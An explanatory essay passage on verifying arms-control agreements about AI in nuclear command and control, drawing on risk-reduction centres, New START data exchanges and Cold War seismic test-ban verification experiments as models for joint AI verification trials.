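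The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that AI arms control will fail without a way to check commitments. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China, Russia and the United States could voluntarily keep to 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, but that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. It also notes that critics have called China's proposed no-first-use agreement unenforceable and potentially counterproductive.

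Critics fear that limits on autonomous systems near nuclear forces would have the same weakness as a no-first-use pledge. A state can make that pledge and still keep every weapon it would need to strike first, so a careful rival continues to plan for a first strike. The pledge then achieves little, and it does harm if the rival believes it and relaxes.

A government that trusted its rival's pledge against machine launch could put itself in danger if, in a conventional war, it jammed the links between the rival's headquarters and its missiles. If the rival had secretly built an automatic mode, the loss of those links might help to trigger it. A sensible government would therefore accept the pledge and still avoid jamming the links. On those terms an unverified pledge seems worth having, because it may restrain the state that makes it and leaves the other side no worse off. The case is weaker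 for a pledge to keep armed drones away from submarines, because a navy that trusted it might withdraw the patrols that protect them.

Exaggerating what has been agreed could also reduce the pressure for definitions and inspections. The 1994 detargeting pledge was easy to describe as safer than it was, and a headline announcing that leaders have agreed to human control of AI could mislead in the same way.

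### Exchanging data

Some of the channels needed for a first exchange already exist. The United States and Russia operate nuclear risk reduction centres around the clock, and on 11 September 2001 Washington used the link to assure Moscow that its raised alert was not aimed at Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations proposes that China create a similar centre and that the three countries agree to notify each other before certain missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with China and the United States, but those two have none with each other. China nevertheless voluntarily notified the United States of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

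The centres could carry other messages. A navy could announce an uncrewed survey near a rival's submarine base, or report that it had lost control of a vehicle. The recipient could check part of such a notice against its own sensors. A declaration of which command functions use AI would be much harder to check, but it could reveal that the two sides use terms differently. China might declare only launch software, while the United States declared every program that handled warnings. Unless they recognised this difference, the United States might conclude that China was hiding something, and China might conclude that the United States had automated too much.

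Data exchange is the cheapest of the first steps and the easiest to stop. Russia ended its routine New START data exchanges when it suspended the treaty. By then, Russia and the United States had exchanged 20,000 messages, which gave each a detailed picture of the other's forces but did not prevent Russia from ending the exchanges.

### Two experiments in verifying test bans

Technical cooperation on nuclear test bans began long before governments were ready to ban all tests. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, following a Swedish proposal. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral states. They had a mandate to design and test an international exchange of seismic data, but not to negotiate a ban or decide how much certainty would be enough. This narrow mandate allowed them to keep working in years when their governments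 were not negotiating.

In the group's first large trial, in 1984, stations in 37 countries exchanged mainly basic measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. These were too crude to identify many events. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed also exchanging full recordings of the ground's motion, and a second trial in 1991 included them. When negotiations on a complete ban started in 1994, the diplomats had a tested design for the seismic part of the monitoring system, and they finished the treaty in two years.

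The scientists' preparation shortened those negotiations once governments wanted them, but it did not bring them about. The nuclear powers carried out hundreds of explosions while the group was working, and talks began only after the Cold War had ended. The treaty has still not entered into force, although its monitoring network operates.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a narrower dispute. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. The Reagan administration said that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield $Y$ from its magnitude $m$ with a formula of the form

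$$m=a+b\log_{10}Y,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend partly on the rock. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. An explosion of the same size therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan. If the difference in $a$ is 0.35 and $b$ is 0.75, an analyst who uses the Nevada formula for a Soviet test will overestimate the yield by a factor of

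$$10^{0.35/0.75}\approx 2.9.$$

A legal explosion of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 440.

The American government preferred to measure yield with a cable in a hole near the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast it shortens. A larger explosion crushes it faster. The Soviet government preferred seismic measurements, which did not require foreigners to drill near its weapons. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two countries used both methods at both sites, so each could compare them on the same explosion.

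In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed both methods. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 that September, and it entered into force in December, 16 years after it was signed. The experiment helped by replacing an argument about whose method to trust with measurements that both sides had watched, though relations had also improved greatly by then.

### What a joint trial could do for AI

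Trials with a mock launch console could follow the same approach, with each government using its own tools to search the other's console. The seismologists had a large advantage, though, because they could practice on earthquakes every day. Inspectors of command software would have to invent every test case, and might miss the trick a real cheater would use.

Some smaller trials could come sooner. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. These experiments use nuclear material but are meant to stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain and France took up the idea in a statement in May 2026. Observers would learn nothing about AI,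 but the visits could help address accusations of secret testing and would give the United States, Russia and China practice in hosting each other again.

For software, the pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute is a working example. According to Lawfare, the participants could inspect the code together before running it on private data. Rival governments could try this with invented command logs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons to face severe political difficulty, but thinks early research can reduce the cost and security risk of later agreements. The work of the Group of Scientific Experts broadly had this effect.

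Chinese and Western researchers have already begun to work together on verification. In their joint paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) use past cooperation to explore how the two countries might verify agreements on advanced AI. The paper covers civilian as well as military risks, and the researchers do not speak for their governments.

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and James McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and that good technical work on AI may fail when somebody has to turn it into a diplomatic agreement and a lasting institution. They propose an "expert verification exchange", want specialists in AI and nuclear weapons to talk more, and urge them to prepare the technical work now even if an agreement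 looks unlikely.

The history of the test bans supports starting technical exchanges before formal negotiations, since two decades of seismic trials would have been hard to fit into a two-year negotiation. An exchange would also be inexpensive and could start with unclassified equipment. Its value for nuclear command would depend heavily on who took part. American AI engineers and arms control specialists could find many technical mistakes in each other's plans, but they could only guess which inspections the Chinese or Russian military would refuse. The seismologists could find out what Moscow would accept because Soviet experts took part in their talks and could send questions home.
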